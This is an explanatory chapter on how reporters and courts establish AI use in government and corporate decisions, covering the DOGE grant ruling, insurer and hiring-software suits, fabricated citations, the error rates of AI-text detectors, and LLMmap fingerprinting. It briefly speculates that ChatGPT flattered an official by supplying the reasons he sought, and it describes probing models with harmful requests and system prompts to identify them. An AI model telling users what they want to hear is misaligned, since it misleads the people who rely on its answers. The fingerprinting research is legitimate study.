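According to McMahon, the government suggested that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT and not from the government. She rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the answers, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared the argument to lawyers blaming ChatGPT for invented citations in their briefs. She held that once the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes.

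The ruling is about responsibility and would apply even if ChatGPT had only repeated what Fox already thought. It helps people who want to challenge a decision, because an agency can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software discriminated. But a court can hold an agency responsible for an AI label without deciding whether the label affected the decision.

McMahon also writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had guessed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. This is plausible, since chatbots often tell users what they seem to want to hear, but nobody tested it in court, so her remark is speculation rather than a finding. The model answered "No" to some descriptions, and asking whether something relates "at all" to DEI invites a yes even from a model that doesn't tend to please users.

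The judge granted the plaintiffs summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Some Signal messages between officials had been deleted automatically, but she refused to infer that they would have hurt the government's case, partly because the plaintiffs had won without them.

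The government's loss is not final. The federal appeals court in New York is considering the equal protection question, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. Even if the appeal succeeds and the cancellations are found lawful, the spreadsheet would be just as strong as evidence that Fox used ChatGPT.

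### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Two well-known suits against companies have produced less evidence about individual decisions. The first concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with earlier patients. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. In November 2023 the estates of two men sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. The men had been in its Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that replaces the US government's health cover for older people. The estates allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions to override doctors and cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth replied that the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

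In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces the state laws behind them. He let two contract claims continue. The insurer's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a central question is whether they did. On a motion to dismiss, the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The ruling therefore allows the estates to pursue their remaining claims but does not establish that nH Predict made any coverage decisions.

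Deployment is easy to establish because UnitedHealth does not dispute that the tool existed and that staff used it. A log entry for one of the two men would establish case use. The most useful evidence of influence would be instructions to staff and a comparison of each prediction with the date payment stopped. The medical news site STAT reported in 2023, from internal documents and interviews, that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. If the documents are genuine and managers enforced that target, the target is strong evidence of influence across the group. Lawyers could get the same documents through discovery and question the managers about them.

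The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate above 90 percent, based on the share of appealed denials that are overturned. This became the best-known number in the case, and news headlines soon described an AI with a 90 percent error rate. But the complaint also says that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to do so. The high success rate suggests that many of the appealed denials were wrong, but it doesn't show how often the tool's predictions were wrong or how many of the denials followed them.

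### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in California in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

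According to the complaint, Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing is good evidence that no person read the application carefully, unless the employer had staff working at that hour. It is weaker evidence of AI, because a fixed rule such as "reject anyone without the required licence" works just as fast. The employer's settings would show whether the rejection came from AI or a fixed rule.

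In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if it screened applicants for them. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age discrimination claim together. At that stage a judge decides only whether the applicants are alike enough to proceed as a group. Neither ruling found that the software had discriminated against anyone or scored Mobley.

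During that dispute, Workday said that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. That figure includes every rejection sent through the system, even those by managers who never used a scoring feature, so it is not a count of rejections by AI.

That July, Lin extended the group to include people screened with HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had bought, and told Workday to list the customers that had enabled them. The list would be much more useful than the 1.1 billion figure because it would show which employers had enabled the features. An applicant would still need evidence about their own application.

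The rulings described here are from 2024 and 2025. A later order or settlement can change what is known or still in dispute, so any claim about either company's case needs a date.

### Complaints, rulings and settlements

Reporters have a practical reason to quote complaints because most US states protect fair and accurate accounts of court filings, even if the filings turn out to be wrong. An allegation in a complaint is therefore safer to publish than the same claim from an unnamed source, though it is not better evidence. Lawyers write complaints before discovery, partly from news reports, so an article that cites a complaint may be indirectly citing an earlier article.

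| Court paper | What it can establish about the software |
|---|---|
| Complaint | What one side says happened |
| Refusal to dismiss the case | The claim could succeed if the alleged facts are true |
| Preliminary approval of a group | The members' claims are similar enough to proceed together |
| Deposition | What one witness swore to, which others may contradict |
| Admission | A fact that the party can't normally go on to dispute in that case |
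| Summary judgment | The decisive facts are not in genuine dispute |
| Settlement | What the parties agreed to do, and often nothing about what happened |

A settlement can permanently prevent outsiders from seeing the evidence. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a suit by the US agency that enforces job discrimination law. The agency had alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegation. Law firms and reporters widely called it the first settlement over AI hiring bias, but the software may have only applied fixed age limits that someone typed into it.

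### Secrets that survive a lawsuit

Litigants who win access to a document may be unable to share it with the public. Companies often hand over code only under a protective order, which limits who may see it and forbids them to discuss it. In Houston, teachers sued over a commercial scoring system that the school district used in deciding whose contracts to end. Their expert got far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their own scores. The district settled before trial that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

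Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS, the tool that scored him, weighed the facts about him, because the company behind it treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin court ruled that it was enough for him to be able to check his questionnaire answers and the public records the tool used. It also required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret. But correct inputs can still produce a bad score if the weights are wrong, and a warning does not help a defendant find the error. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

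Governments can go further and invoke state secrets. In the leading American case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, the families argued that it contained evidence of negligence and no real secrets. Al-Rawi's family would face the same privilege if they sued over the strike in al-Qaim. Their suit might be dismissed before the privilege came up, because US law bars most claims for damages over combat or over injuries abroad.

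In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a nonprofit newsroom, access to the source code of BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio had found that BOSCO wrongly turned down some eligible people, including some on widows' pensions, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither ground outweighed the public's interest in seeing how a program applies the law to people's rights.

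Civio won under a law on access to public information, so it did not need a client who had lost money, and no protective order restricted the result to the lawyers in the case. Spain also had a weaker case for secrecy than the company behind COMPAS, because a government has less reason to protect a program from competitors.

BOSCO applies fixed rules that people wrote, so it is not an AI system, and its code reveals more than the code of many AI tools would. With the right version of the code and an applicant's data, an expert can work out what the program should have answered and why. For the welfare model in Rotterdam, reporters needed the trained model file as well as the code. Code would be even less useful for the humanities grants, where the important evidence was a one-line prompt and a column of answers.

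### When an agency writes a rule with AI

US agencies must also keep a record when they write regulations. They publish a proposal, take public comments, and have to respond to the significant ones. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. If someone challenges such a rule in court, the judge may have to decide whether the prompts and outputs belong in the record.

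The argument for including AI summaries and their prompts in the administrative record starts from the test McMahon applied in December 2025, which covers whatever the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. If an agency receives 20,000 comments and its officials read only a ten-page AI summary, the summary is what they considered. Without the summary and the prompt, a court can't tell whether the model left out the challenger's objection. US courts already expect agencies to disclose the technical studies behind a rule, and a summary that officials read in place of the evidence serves much the same purpose.

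The argument against including exchanges with AI in the record is that agencies don't normally have to produce their drafts. Officials need room to try out bad ideas, and in 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington held that papers showing an agency's internal deliberations are not part of the record. An agency lawyer who asks Gemini to shorten a paragraph is making a request that lawyers have long made of junior colleagues. Including every such exchange would fill the record with trivia and give staff a reason to use their personal accounts.

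Whether a model's output belongs in the record is better judged by what the agency used it for than by the fact that a model wrote it. Output used to sort the comments, estimate a cost or supply a reason belongs in the record, because the agency relied on it as evidence or analysis. A sentence that the model only reworded usually doesn't. Some cases will fall in between, such as a first draft containing a justification that nobody at the agency had thought of before the model produced it.

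Judge McMahon's case is a useful but indirect precedent. Her list of what the first 27 documents lacked includes material on keyword screening and generative AI, along with the selection criteria. But the case was about cancelled grants, and the ChatGPT answers were the stated reasons for many of the cancellations. She also decided it on constitutional grounds and on DOGE's lack of authority, and left open the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs both rulemaking and the record.

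## Signs of AI in published documents

Readers of a published report usually have only the finished text, though a court can order an agency to hand over its prompts. People who paste from a chatbot sometimes leave traces of it in the report. The table lists four kinds of trace, from strongest to weakest, with an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
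| Tool marker | A code that ChatGPT adds to its links | An official used ChatGPT only to find a real article, and then read it |
| Pasted chatbot phrase | "Here is a more formal version of your letter" | The document quotes a chatbot on purpose |
| Reference that does not exist | A real author's name on an invented title | The writer copied somebody else's mistaken reference |
| Statistical style | A detector's "AI" label | A person wrote the text and had software polish it, or the text is formulaic |

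### Tool markers and pasted phrases

In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood illness in America, written by a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that some of the studies cited in the report did not exist. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprinted Washington Post story, added that some links in the report's 522 footnotes contained the string "oaicite". ChatGPT users have found the same string in its output. A person is very unlikely to type it by accident, so it is very strong evidence of AI use. It also partly identifies the system, because it points to OpenAI.

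The marker almost proves that some of the text passed through ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT contributed. The Post therefore went slightly too far in calling it a definitive sign that somebody had used AI to collect the research. One of the markers was in a link to a real article about baby formula on Wirecutter, the New York Times's product review site. Whoever added the link may have read the article and chosen to cite it, or may have asked ChatGPT only to tidy a list of sources. An official can also unknowingly copy a marker from a consultant's memo.

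Markers are also easy to delete. The White House removed one marker on the afternoon of the NOTUS story and the Wirecutter marker that evening, so anyone who first downloaded the report the next day would have missed both.

The afternoon edit also removed the words "corrected hyperlinks". A chatbot might put that above a list of links it had repaired, but so might a human assistant, so the phrase is weak evidence. "As an AI language model, I cannot" is much stronger evidence, because people don't write that about themselves. The surrounding page still matters, since a staff manual on chatbots might quote the phrase as an example.

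### References that do not exist

Chatbots can produce a correctly formatted reference, with a real journal and a plausible title, to an article that does not exist. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) shows how to check such a reference. The MAHA report cited a paper in JAMA Pediatrics on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic. A search for the title found nothing. The DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, led to an error page. The journal issue had another article, by different people, where the paper should have been.

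Someone who misremembers a real paper usually gets one detail of the citation wrong, not three. But people invented references long before chatbots existed, and writers copy false ones from each other without checking them. Dead links are much weaker evidence than invented references. The Post found at least 21 in the MAHA report, but web pages disappear all the time. Misdescribed studies are weak evidence too, because people also make that kind of mistake. One researcher, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that the report had named the wrong journal for her study and treated it as a study of children, when the participants were college students.

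The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". Asked whether AI had been involved, she referred reporters to the health department, which did not reply to Tuquero's outlet, PolitiFact. The corrections went beyond formatting. The first version cited a nonexistent paper for its claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases, and the updated version has no percentages. The published text is consistent with either ChatGPT supplying the figure along with the reference or an official writing the figure first and then asking for a source.

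### The teen pregnancy ruling

In June 2026 the same health department issued new funding notices for a programme to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required grant recipients to teach "body literacy" (an understanding of how a healthy body works) and cited seven articles in support. Hennepin County, Minnesota, and three other plaintiffs sued. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) summarises a sworn declaration by one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, who had looked up all seven articles. Two appeared to be invented. Three were attributed to real people who had written articles with similar titles, but the journals named had never published the cited articles. Nobody challenged the other two.

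On August 19 Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in the notices. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" but did not find that the department had used AI. In that passage he relied on Talmor's check of the references, not on a prompt, a log or a witness from the department. His statement about the citations is provisional because he was ruling on early evidence, before any trial.

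*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) granted part of what the plaintiffs wanted and blocked the policy until a final ruling. The main legal problem was that the department had probably imposed unreasonable requirements without explaining them properly, so Cooper could have reached the same result if a person, rather than an AI system, had made up the references. Crosscheck overstates the ruling by reporting that a judge "found" that the policy rested on citations that do not exist. It also says at one point that five of the seven citations were not real, although it counts two as invented and three as misattributed.

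### Deloitte's two uses of AI

In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a review of the system that Australia's employment department uses to enforce conditions on welfare payments. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, told reporters that the 237-page report was "full of fabricated references", according to Fortune (2025). The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte eventually admitted what had gone wrong with the references.

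Emails published in *Urgent response requested* (Rishniw, 2025) show how strong this kind of evidence can be. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books listed under her name did not exist, and the report cited one of them on five pages. The department's deputy secretary forwarded a journalist's questions to Deloitte, whose staff apologised for "poorly transcribed citations and references", an innocent explanation that was at best incomplete.

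Deloitte (2025) described two uses of AI in a letter released under freedom-of-information law. Its team had used ChatGPT-based tools, with the department's consent, to analyse computer code. Just before delivery, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The company confirmed that generative AI had caused the errors in the references. Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary, replied that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11.

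According to Deloitte's covering letter, the revised report now records the agreed use of the code-analysis tools but does not mention MyAssist and ChatGPT, the chatbots that had handled the citations. The company's public disclosure, quoted in Accounting Times, identifies the model behind the code-analysis tools as GPT-4o. The chatbots produced the false references, but a reader who knew about the errors would naturally blame the system named in the disclosure. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the letter gives no version for ChatGPT, so the model that invented Crawford's books is still unknown.

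Deloitte maintains that its findings did not change. Its staff had drafted the citations before giving them to the chatbots, which supports this claim. But this is the company's assessment of its own work, and the report needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

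### How a text classifier works

Most documents contain no markers or invented references, so researchers turn to text classifiers, programs that estimate from the wording whether AI wrote a passage. The simplest kind, described in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), runs the text through a language model and measures how predictable each word is:

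score = (1/n) × Σ log p(word<sub>i</sub> | the words before it)

One kind of detector scores a document using the probability that a language model gives to each word. Chatbots tend to produce probable words, so a high score suggests AI, but official prose is also predictable. A tax notice may repeat sentences from thousands of earlier notices, and the detector could flag it even if nobody at the tax office has ever used a chatbot.

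The leading commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching AI versions so that the network can't just learn which topics chatbots write about. They also search for human texts that the network wrongly flags and train it further on them. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one and returns the fraction that looks AI-generated. It has no access to anyone's chat history. Such tools can't yet reliably identify which model produced a text, which is easier for someone who can query the system directly.

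### How often detectors are wrong

Among AI detection companies, Pangram claims 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero claims 99.39 percent, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Independent tests from 2026 support the claim that the best detectors rarely flag human writing, but also show that AI text often goes undetected.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.02 percent, though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 0.11 percent. When language models rewrote abstracts, Pangram labelled 26.5 percent of the results in the social sciences fully human, rising to 45.2 percent in the health sciences. The miss rate depended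 strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting, so last year's figure may not apply to this year's chatbots.

Small tests can make detectors look more accurate than they are. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 percent of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 200 human texts right. The choice of detector also matters. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, and found that Originality.ai caught more AI text but also flagged more human writing.

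Both leading detectors have a "mixed" category for text that seems partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested the detectors on university application essays from before ChatGPT's release. False alarms were rare for the "AI" label but much more common when "mixed" was also counted. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence results raised the false alarm rate about tenfold. A reporter who writes that a detector "found AI" in a letter should therefore give the exact label.

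### What a single flag is worth

Suppose a reporter runs 1,000 documents from one agency through a detector that catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. The fewer of the documents AI wrote, the less the reporter can trust a flag.

| | If AI wrote 5% | If AI wrote 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents | 50 | 5 |
| Correct flags (90%) | 45 | 4.5 |
| Human documents | 950 | 995 |
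| False flags (1%) | 9.5 | 9.95 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 45 / 54.5 ≈ 83% | 4.5 / 14.45 ≈ 31% |

The likelihood ratio of a flag is 90 in both columns, but in the second the prior odds are so low that most flags are false. An 83 percent chance is also a poor basis for naming an official, since about one accusation in six would be false.

Pangram's results on abstracts would make a flag more convincing. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02 percent and a detection rate of 60 percent, about 94 percent of flags would be correct even if AI wrote only 0.5 percent of the documents. With a false-alarm rate of 0.11 percent, the figure falls to 73 percent. A rate measured on scientific abstracts may not hold for welfare letters. The reporter can get a better estimate by running the agency's documents from 2021, before ChatGPT, through the same detector, since almost any flag among them is a false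 alarm.

### Estimating the overall share

The same rates can be used to estimate how much of a collection AI wrote. Flags come from both AI and human documents:

flag rate = share × detection rate + (1 − share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the share gives:

share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the second column of the table, the detector flags 14.45 documents in 1,000, or 1.445 percent.

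(0.01445 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.005

The formula recovers the true share, 0.5 percent, even though more than two thirds of the flags are wrong. The reporter needs to know only roughly how many flags are false to estimate the share, but must know whether a particular document's flag is false before accusing its author.

The estimate can still be wrong. If the false-alarm rate on these documents were really 1.4 percent, the same flags would imply a share of only about 0.05 percent. Chance also matters when the share is this small, because the number of flags in a sample of 1,000 would typically vary by about four, nearly as large as the excess the reporter is trying to measure. A sample of 20,000 would be much more reliable.

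*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used old pages to estimate how much of the web AI has written. The researchers assumed that an open detector's flags on pages from a control period were false alarms, then checked this with another detector, Pangram. Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged. Those 1,593 flags were therefore almost certainly errors, and the researchers could correct for them.

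### AI text in US and Chinese government documents

In their 2026 study, Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram on 3,068 public documents from four American and six Chinese sources. The American sources were the Federal Register (where agencies publish rules and notices), the White House science office, the army journal *Military Review*, and news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Chinese sources were the internet regulator (CAC), the science ministry (MOST), commentary in the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, and three collections from the central government's website. The researchers took up to 100 documents per source for each of 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026.

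Pangram returned the fraction of each document's text that it classified as AI. In 2021 the average was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it was 0.07 for the Chinese sources (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01 to 0.11). These intervals overlap too much to show which government uses more AI. Four sources had a statistically significant signal in 2026, meaning that their intervals excluded zero.

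| Source | 2021 average | 2025 average | 2026 average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) |
| CAC | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.19) |
| MOST | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |
| *Military Review* | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) |

DARPA's average was 0.08, but it came from only 13 documents, and its interval included zero. The White House science office scored zero across just five documents, which is little evidence that its staff avoid chatbots.

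Pangram might have flagged a few of the regulator's documents in full or a little of many, so an average of 0.13 doesn't mean that AI wrote 13 percent of them. The averages are also not corrected for AI text that Pangram missed. In the web study, Pangram caught 70.8 percent of AI texts in languages other than English. If that rate applied here and there were no false alarms, the Chinese average of 0.07 would imply that AI wrote about 10 percent of the text. But Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that there is little independent evidence of how well Pangram works in Chinese. Changes over time are also hard to interpret, because newer chatbots may be easier or harder to detect. The small fall at *PLA Daily* could be due to a change of model.

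The two researchers observe that the signs of AI in American documents come mostly from publications some distance from policymaking, while those in Chinese documents come from publications closer to it. The Chinese finding is less secure. Their sample from the internet regulator combines binding rules with news and commentary, and the fully flagged document they print is a commentary praising a policy on digital services for foreign visitors. That commentary is not evidence that the regulator drafts rules with AI. Similarly, a flagged essay in *Military Review* is evidence about the officer or researcher who wrote it, and the journal states that its authors' views are not necessarily the army's.

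Pangram and a small-grants programme run by BlueDot Impact helped fund the study, and Pangram benefits if governments and newsrooms come to see its detector as a monitoring tool. The near-zero results for 2021 are some reassurance, because a detector that flagged everything would have flagged those documents too. Atkinson and O'Bryan recommend reporting trends across many documents rather than making confident claims about single ones.

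### Detectors in court

US government lawyers have been less cautious. *The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, 2026) describes a voter fraud case in Texas in which prosecutors ran the defence's filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. The results were mixed, and the defence had already disclosed in some filings that AI had helped write parts of them. The prosecutors nevertheless told the court that humans on the defence team had drafted "virtually nothing of substance". A detector can't support that claim, because a lawyer may work out an argument and leave only the wording to a chatbot. The judge also criticised the defence for arguments "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence", but his main complaint was that they had no merit, which he could establish by reading them.

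On the day Koebler's article appeared, the Justice Department's ethics office revealed that it had referred two department lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, according to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026). An earlier case shows a better way to follow up a suspicion. Salvador's *The Risks of AI in the Courtroom* describes how a judge in North Carolina noticed inaccurate quotations in a government brief, suspected AI and called a hearing to question the lawyer, who later resigned.

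### Drafting and deciding

These signs concern how a text was written, which may differ from how the decision behind it was made. (A match between a policy's content and a chatbot's answer, as in the dispute over the 2025 US tariff formula, is a separate matter.) An official may decide to stop a payment and ask a chatbot only to word the letter. Atkinson and O'Bryan disclose that language models helped them draft their paper, but say the claims and analytical choices were their own. A detector that flagged their prose would be right, but the result would not show who chose the ten sources. The distinction is smaller when the text is itself the decision, as with Kingsland's data center ordinance.

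An institution can also automate its decisions but write all its documents by hand. The Australian welfare system that Deloitte reviewed uses software to apply more than 370 fixed rules to people on income support, without any AI. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the software often automated decisions that the law reserves for officials, and that there was no record of officials making them. Three errors in the system had harmed at least 1,326 people. Two of them went unnoticed for more than five years, whereas a reader with a library catalogue could discover within minutes that Crawford's two books did not exist. No text classifier would have detected any of the problems in the welfare system.

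## Testing a system from outside

Outsiders are more likely to find errors like those in Australia's welfare system if they can submit cases to a system and check its answers, or run a copy of the program. If the system is a language model, its answers may also help identify it.

### Changing one input

In an input-output test, a tester gives a system two cases that differ in one respect and compares the results. Suppose the benefits office has an online form that immediately tells people whether they need an interview. The tester fills it in twice with the same income, rent and savings, changing only the number of children. If only the second version leads to an interview, the number of children probably made the difference. The tester should also submit identical forms several times, because some systems select people at random and a language model can answer the same question differently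 on each run.

Making a false claim to a real benefits office may be a crime, so testers more often examine websites open to anyone. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the newsroom More Perfect Union tested Instacart, an American service that sells groceries from other companies' stores. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at two Target and three Safeway stores. Volunteers, most on a video call, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time, and took screenshots of the prices. The researchers removed incomplete or incorrect files and analysed prices from 193 of the 437 people who sent them in.

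Seventy-four percent of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. Basket totals varied by about 7 percent on average, from which the researchers estimated a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a household of four. That figure seems to be the difference between a household that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest, and the tests did not follow anyone over time.

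Timing cannot explain the price differences, because all the shoppers looked at once. Location is an unlikely cause, because a group in one room in Washington got the same kind of results as people on video calls. The researchers lost more than half of the submissions, so it is less certain how many shoppers got each price, but two good screenshots are enough to establish that a price differed.

The tests are much weaker evidence of why a particular shopper got a particular price. Prices did not differ meaningfully by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. But the researchers had no shopping histories for the Safeway tests, and with fewer than 200 people in total, they could have missed a small effect. Instacart told them that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in the price tests. The results fit that account. For example,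 one shopper with the cheapest basket got the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, which would be odd if the software had marked that person as a bargain hunter.

It was also unclear at first who set these prices, and a tester with only the screenshots might have blamed Target. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge, and that it had been testing how large the charge should be.

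None of this establishes that AI set the prices, because a short program could give each shopper a random number and look up the price in a table that a manager had typed in. The evidence for AI comes from Instacart's marketing. Instacart bought the pricing company Eversight in 2022 and advertises its software with the words "Optimize your pricing with AI". The software may well use machine learning to choose which prices to try or to analyse what people bought, but a screenshot would show neither. Even so, *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) appeared with a photo caption stating that the study had found Instacart "using AI to set prices".

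Instacart publicly replied that the tests "are not dynamic pricing" because prices "never change in real time" (CBS, 2025). This denial is narrow, since prices can stay the same all day and still differ between customers. Instacart ended the programme on December 22. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) called it the end of "AI-powered pricing experiments". Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) opened by reporting that some customers had seen different prices for the same product, which the screenshots had established.

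### Examining the software itself

An investigator with a copy of a program can look for rules that no outside query would trigger. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained an app that police in Xinjiang, in north-west China, used to communicate with a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform combines data about people and flags some of them to officials as potential threats. Human Rights Watch spent 14 months reverse engineering the app (working out what its code does from the finished program) with the German security firm Cure53, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App to Spy*.

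The app's code listed the kinds of people officers had to collect data on. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) counts 36, including people who had stopped using smartphones. The list is strong evidence of what the police were looking for because it does not depend on a witness's memory or motives. But the app was only the part of the system on officers' phones, so its code could not fully show how the central platform combined the data, whether it used machine learning, or whether it had flagged a particular detainee.

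The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model could change one answer for a made-up welfare recipient and see how the score moved. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded, in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. A model can discriminate by ethnicity without a field for it, for example by using a person's language skills. Experts told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that the model did little better than choosing people at random.

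The city told the reporters that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Running the model also gives better evidence of influence than most outsiders get. Rotterdam scored about 30,000 people. If changing one answer in a person's real data moves their score from above the cut-off for investigation to below it, that answer probably made the difference to the referral. However, an investigation could also start for another reason, such as a tip from a neighbour.

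### Asking a model its name

Outsiders rarely get the file of a commercial language model, but they can often send it questions. They can ask which model it is, though the answer may be wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that answered incorrectly. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba named Google's DeepMind. Developers often train models on text from other companies' chatbots, especially OpenAI's, and a model trained this way can learn to give the other chatbot's name as its own.

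Even a correct answer usually gives only the model's family, such as Llama, not the version. Only one of the models the researchers tried gave its exact version. A service's operator can also override the answer with a system prompt, hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. If the benefits office writes "You are Clara, the office's assistant", the model will probably give its name as Clara.

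A model that calls itself ChatGPT is only slightly more likely to come from OpenAI than the base rate suggests. The name it gives can still be useful as one clue among several, because different models tend to make different mistakes.

### How fingerprinting works

Pasquini and his colleagues built LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model from its answers to eight questions. They chose the questions from about 50 candidates, looking for ones that complemented each other. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts.

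| Kind of question | Example | What can differ between models |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | "Who created you?" | The company named, often wrongly |
| Harmful request | How to build a bomb | The wording of the refusal |
| Question with an expected answer | "Is climate change real?" | The style and detail of the answer |
| Mixed languages | A greeting in French, English and Spanish | The language of the reply |

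LLMmap sends the eight questions and collects the answers. A standard program converts each question and each answer into 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A small neural network then combines the eight pairs into one signature. In one version, the network picks the most likely of the 42 models it was trained to recognize. In the other, the tool compares the signature, a list of 384 numbers, with those in a database and returns the model with the closest one, so users can add new models without retraining the network.

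To train the network, the researchers ran each model in 75 simulated applications with different system prompts and settings. They then tested the network on applications not used in training. The first version identified the right model 95.3 percent of the time with all eight questions and about 90 percent of the time with three. The database version was right 91 percent of the time for models used in training and 81 percent for models added later.

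These figures apply only if the true model is on the list. If it isn't, the closest signature belongs to the wrong model, and a careless user will report that model's name. The researchers built a check for unknown models, which was right about 82 percent of the time. An operator can also interfere with the test. When the simulated applications replaced refusals and any answers that mentioned a model or company, accuracy fell by more than half, although the researchers recovered most of it by switching to other types of questions.

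### Comparing a service with a reference model

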